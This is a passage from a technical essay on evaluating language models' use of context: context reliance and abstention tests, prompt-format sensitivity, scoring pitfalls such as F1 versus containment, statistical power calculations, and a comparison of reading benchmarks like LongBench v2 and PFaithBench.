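Context gain measures comprehension when the texts are accurate. To measure context reliance, the evaluator needs a second version of each text that gives a different answer from the one the model has learned. A third version, with the key information removed, tests whether the model abstains.

Making the third version takes care, because the rest of the text may still imply the answer. To build PFaithBench, Zhang and colleagues had a language model remove the key information from passages from two sources, or make it vague, and two postgraduate students then checked the results. Of the 1,000 questions from each source, 762 from one and 791 from the other passed.

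An evaluation needs texts that contain the answer as well as texts that lack it. OLMo 3 7B abstained on 87.8% of the questions whose text lacked the answer, the highest rate among the 39 models tested, so an evaluation with only those texts would have ranked it first. But it also failed to use a text that contained the answer more often than any other model, abstaining on 48.4% of those questions.

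Zhang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the correct answer when the text didn't contain it, which they call internal knowledge leakage. All the models did this to some degree, and in most model families the larger ones did it more. If leakage rose after a stage of training while accuracy with complete texts stayed the same, the model's behavior would have changed when the text lacks the answer, with no sign that it had become worse at using texts that contain the answer.

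### Prompt format and wording

The evaluator should run each tuned checkpoint with and without its chat template, and give the base model plain-text prompts, preferably with a few worked examples.

The wording of the instruction can matter as much as the template. Choi gave Qwen3 models ten paraphrases of an instruction to judge whether a passage answers a search query, and scored how well each model ranked the relevant passages on a scale from 0 to 1. Before Choi fine-tuned the models, the smallest one scored from 0.20 to 0.48, depending on the paraphrase. Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.28 under one paraphrase but by only 0.07 under another.

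Fine-tuning also made the two smaller models 54–71% less sensitive to wording. A comparison that uses a single awkward instruction could therefore make the earlier checkpoint seem much worse at using context than it is. Averaging over several paraphrases of the instruction reduces this problem. Choi's starting models were already instruction-tuned, and a base model might be even more sensitive.

Telling a model to reason before answering can also change its score a lot. On LongBench v2, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 29.8% to 36.2% with the same weights. That gain is larger than any change in overall score in the Writing-RL experiments. An evaluator should test every checkpoint once with an immediate answer and once with reasoning first.

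### Finding the evidence and using it

A model can fail on a long document because it doesn't find the relevant passage, or because it finds the passage but uses it badly. Moving the passage between the beginning, middle and end of the document tests for the first problem but doesn't fully separate the two.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) padded ordinary test questions with irrelevant essays. They asked models both to copy out the evidence and to solve the problem, so they could separately measure whether models found the evidence and whether they used it correctly. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still copy the evidence word for word in 970 of 1,000 general knowledge questions, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

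Distraction by the essays can't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, even with the evidence right before the question, and when the researchers blocked all attention to the filler. With attention blocked, Llama's accuracy at adding up three numbers from a list dropped from 97% to 47%.

These were finished chat models, so the results don't show that chat training caused the weakness. But the method would work well for comparing checkpoints. Each checkpoint could copy out the relevant passage from the long text, answer the question from the long text, and answer it from the passage alone. If a later checkpoint got worse at both ways of answering but not at copying, it would have a comprehension problem. If it got worse only at answering from the long text, it could still find and understand the passage, but the length of the input would be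 making its answers worse.

The evaluator must also check that the evidence reached the model. In the dispute over misleading answers, the software had cut the evidence out of most of the training stories when it shortened them. LongBench v2 removes the middle of any text that doesn't fit in a model's context window, and 108 of its 503 texts are longer than 128,000 words, so no model with a 128,000-token window can receive them in full. A missing passage lowers every checkpoint's score in the same way, so it is more likely to hide a loss in the use of context than to create a false one. Cutting off the output is a more serious problem, because it penalises the checkpoint that writes more before answering.

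### How scoring can create a loss

Suppose the question is how many days' notice a party must give to end a licence, and the reference answer is "thirty". A base model that writes "thirty" has an F1 score of 1. A chat model might write: "Under clause 14 of the agreement, either party may end the licence by giving the other party thirty days' notice." Only one of these 20 words matches the reference, so precision is 1/20. Recall is 1, because the answer includes the whole reference, and the score is

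$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.05\times 1}{0.05+1}\approx 0.10$$

Both models pass a containment test, which only checks whether the reference appears somewhere in the answer. Suppose the base model gets 70% of such questions right in one word, while the chat model gets 80% right in 20 words. If wrong answers score zero, the average F1 falls from 0.70 to 0.08 even though accuracy has improved.

Containment scoring can accept wrong answers. If the correct answer is "thirty", it would accept "sixty days, not thirty", and a long answer is more likely to include the right word by accident. It is safer to have the model put a short final answer on a separate line and score only that.

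Bai and colleagues made LongBench v2 entirely multiple-choice because they consider F1 unreliable. *HeadMem* (2026) still reports official F1 scores on the older LongBench. F1's unreliability is less of a problem there because the paper compares ways of storing context for the same model, and these should change answer style much less than training does.

Guessing on multiple-choice questions shrinks the measured loss. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores $k+(1-k)/4$, so a 2-point fall in the score means a fall of about 2.7 points in $k$. The method of choosing an option can matter too. In another of Choi's experiments, fine-tuning seemed to make a model more sensitive to wording when it wrote its answers freely, but not when Choi compared the probabilities of the two possible labels. The model wrote a valid label more than 99% of the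 time, so badly formatted answers don't explain the difference.

Long answers usually need an AI judge, and the evaluator should check some of its verdicts by hand, especially where the reference contradicts what the judge learned in training. Matching the answers for length also helps. The evaluator can ask every checkpoint for the same number of sentences or compare only answers of similar length.

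*LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for auditing training data that could also be used to score such answers. The tool searches the whole document for support for each sentence of an answer and marks sentences that have none. It also checks whether the answer covers everything the question asked for, so a model can't improve its score by leaving things out. The audit takes about 100 model calls per answer.

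Their audit of seven training sets for long documents also suggests why such training may do little to improve reading. On average, the answers drew on only 12.1% of a document's sections, and when a document was ten times as long, they used only about 40% more evidence. Nearly a quarter of the reasoning steps didn't follow from the evidence given for them.

### How many questions are enough?

After supervised writing training, Qwen2.5-7B's score on LongBench v2 fell from 29.6% to 27.6%. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to be from the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions. For the first score, it is

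$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.296\times 0.704}{503}}\approx 0.020$$

or 2.0 points. If one treats the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −7.6 to +3.6. The result is compatible with a serious loss and with a modest improvement.

Both versions answered the same questions, however, so a paired test, which compares their answers question by question, is usually more precise. Suppose that 20% of the answers change between the two checkpoints, with 11% going from right to wrong and 9% from wrong to right. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions such a test needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is

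$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K+\sigma_B^2/K\big)}{\delta^2}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\delta$ is the change to detect, here 0.02.
- $K$ is the number of times each checkpoint answers each question.
- $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the random variation in each checkpoint's answers to the same question.
- $\omega^2$ measures how much the true difference between the checkpoints varies from question to question.

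With one answer per question, the bracketed term is about 0.20, and the test needs about 3,900 questions. LongBench v2 has about an eighth as many, so it can reliably detect only changes of 5.6 points or more.

It is reasonable to assume that 20% of answers change. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and found that the bracketed expression is usually close to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.21 here. Two checkpoints of the same model may agree more often, and if only 10% of their answers changed, about 1,950 questions would be enough.

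The 503 questions in LongBench v2 cost 100,000 yuan and took more than two months to collect. Asking the same questions repeatedly is much cheaper, and Wang found that most of the noise usually comes from random variation in a model's answers to the same question, which averaging reduces. The next table applies Miller's formula to a 2-point fall. Its last two rows use Wang's estimates from mathematics and programming tests, so they are only a rough guide to reading tests.

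| Method | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Independent scores, one answer per question | 8,000 |
| Paired, one answer per question | 3,900 |
| Paired, for a change in context gain | 7,800 |
| Paired, ten answers per question, noise as in a mathematics test | 1,100 |
| Paired, ten answers per question, noise as in a programming test | 490 |

Context gain needs twice as many questions because it combines two sets of answers, each with its own noise. The calculation assumes that 20% of the answers change with the text and 20% without it, and that these changes are independent. If the programming estimate held for reading, LongBench v2 could detect a 2-point fall in the ordinary score, provided each model answered every question ten times. Miller warns against reducing the noise by lowering the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, because this changes the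 behaviour being tested and can increase the error.

Questions about the same passage provide less information than the same number of questions about different passages. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. When Miller accounted for shared passages in tests of Anthropic's models, the standard error of a DROP score rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. If InstructGPT's scores were about as noisy, the 2-point fall on DROP that remained after OpenAI mixed in pretraining text was roughly one standard error of the difference between the two scores.

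An evaluation with several stages, text types and formats also produces dozens of comparisons, some of which will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other weren't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The evaluator should therefore choose the main comparison in advance.

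Training may have weakened the use of context even if the measured change isn't statistically significant. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a change must be to count as no change. If they chose 2 points, the whole confidence interval would have to lie within 2 points of zero. LongBench v2 can't meet that standard with one answer per question, because the interval would extend almost 4 points either way even if the score didn't change. The approach also includes comparing a model with itself, which should show no difference, and running tests with a known effect, which the evaluation should detect. In a reading test, researchers could create a known effect by deleting the evidence from a tenth of the texts.

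### Which explanation fits the results?

Each of the main explanations predicts a different pattern.

| Explanation | What gets worse | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lost ability | Accuracy with ordinary texts, under every format and instruction | Accuracy without the text |
| Format effect | Accuracy with the chat template, or with one wording | Accuracy of the same weights in another format |
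| Changed policy under conflict | The share of contradicting texts that the model follows | Accuracy with ordinary texts, and context reliance when the user asks for it |
| Longer answers | The share of answers free of unsupported claims | The rate of unsupported claims per sentence |
| General forgetting | Accuracy with and without the text, and on tests without documents | Context gain, at least roughly |

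Several of these explanations can apply at once. A chat model may write longer answers and also follow contradicting texts less often, so the evaluator has to change one condition at a time. Lost ability is the hardest explanation to establish, but it is much more convincing if the later checkpoint still fails with worked examples, with only the relevant passage in the prompt, and on questions that the earlier checkpoint answers easily under the same conditions.

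General forgetting can also hide a decline in reading ability. If a model forgets facts and gets worse at reading, its scores with and without the text both fall, and the context gain may hardly change. This is another reason to look separately at the questions that neither checkpoint can answer without the text.

### What current benchmarks cover

Evaluators don't have to start from scratch, although no single benchmark covers the whole design.

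| Benchmark | Main skill | Length of texts | Contradicting texts | Texts without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2 | Comprehension | 8,000 to 2 million words | No | No |
| NoLiMa | Finding by meaning | Adjustable | Only in a later variant | No |
| FACTS Grounding | Grounding | Up to 32,000 tokens | No | No |
| PFaithBench | Context reliance and abstaining | Short passages | Yes | Yes |

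NoLiMa is a needle test in which the question and the hidden sentence have almost no words in common. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, but it can't name Yuki without the text, so nearly all of its score is context gain. The test is hard for small models. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000.

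The test depends on a fact the model already knows, so a model that had forgotten the fact would seem to have failed to find the sentence. An evaluator could check for this by asking each checkpoint where the Semper Opera House is. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) adds a version in which a second hidden sentence contradicts world knowledge and the model must cite the sentences it used. The citations help an evaluator tell whether a model that answered wrongly missed the evidence or overrode it.

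FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark, comes closest of the four to testing long-form answers. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), AI judges first reject answers that don't do what the user asked, then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining answers. The first step prevents a model from scoring well by saying almost nothing. But each answer gets a single verdict, so a checkpoint that writes more is at a disadvantage.

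The benchmark has 1,719 examples, 860 of them public, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). With the public examples, an evaluator could reliably detect a change of about 3.5 points for a model that scores around 84%. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a second version that uses the same prompts with new judges. Scores from the two versions therefore aren't directly comparable, and an evaluator should use the same judges for every checkpoint.

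PFaithBench comes closest to the design for conflicts and missing answers. It has 3,344 pairs of texts, close to the 3,900 questions in the calculation above, although some pairs share a question. Its passages are too short to test how well a model reads a long document. Zhang and colleagues ran it on released models, then trained four of them further and tested those again, but they didn't compare the checkpoints from a developer's pipeline. Anyone could run it on the public OLMo 3 checkpoints to find out at which stage the 7-billion-parameter model began to abstain so often. Only developers have the intermediate checkpoints of closed models, but they could publish the same comparison in a system card, the document in which they report a new model's test results.
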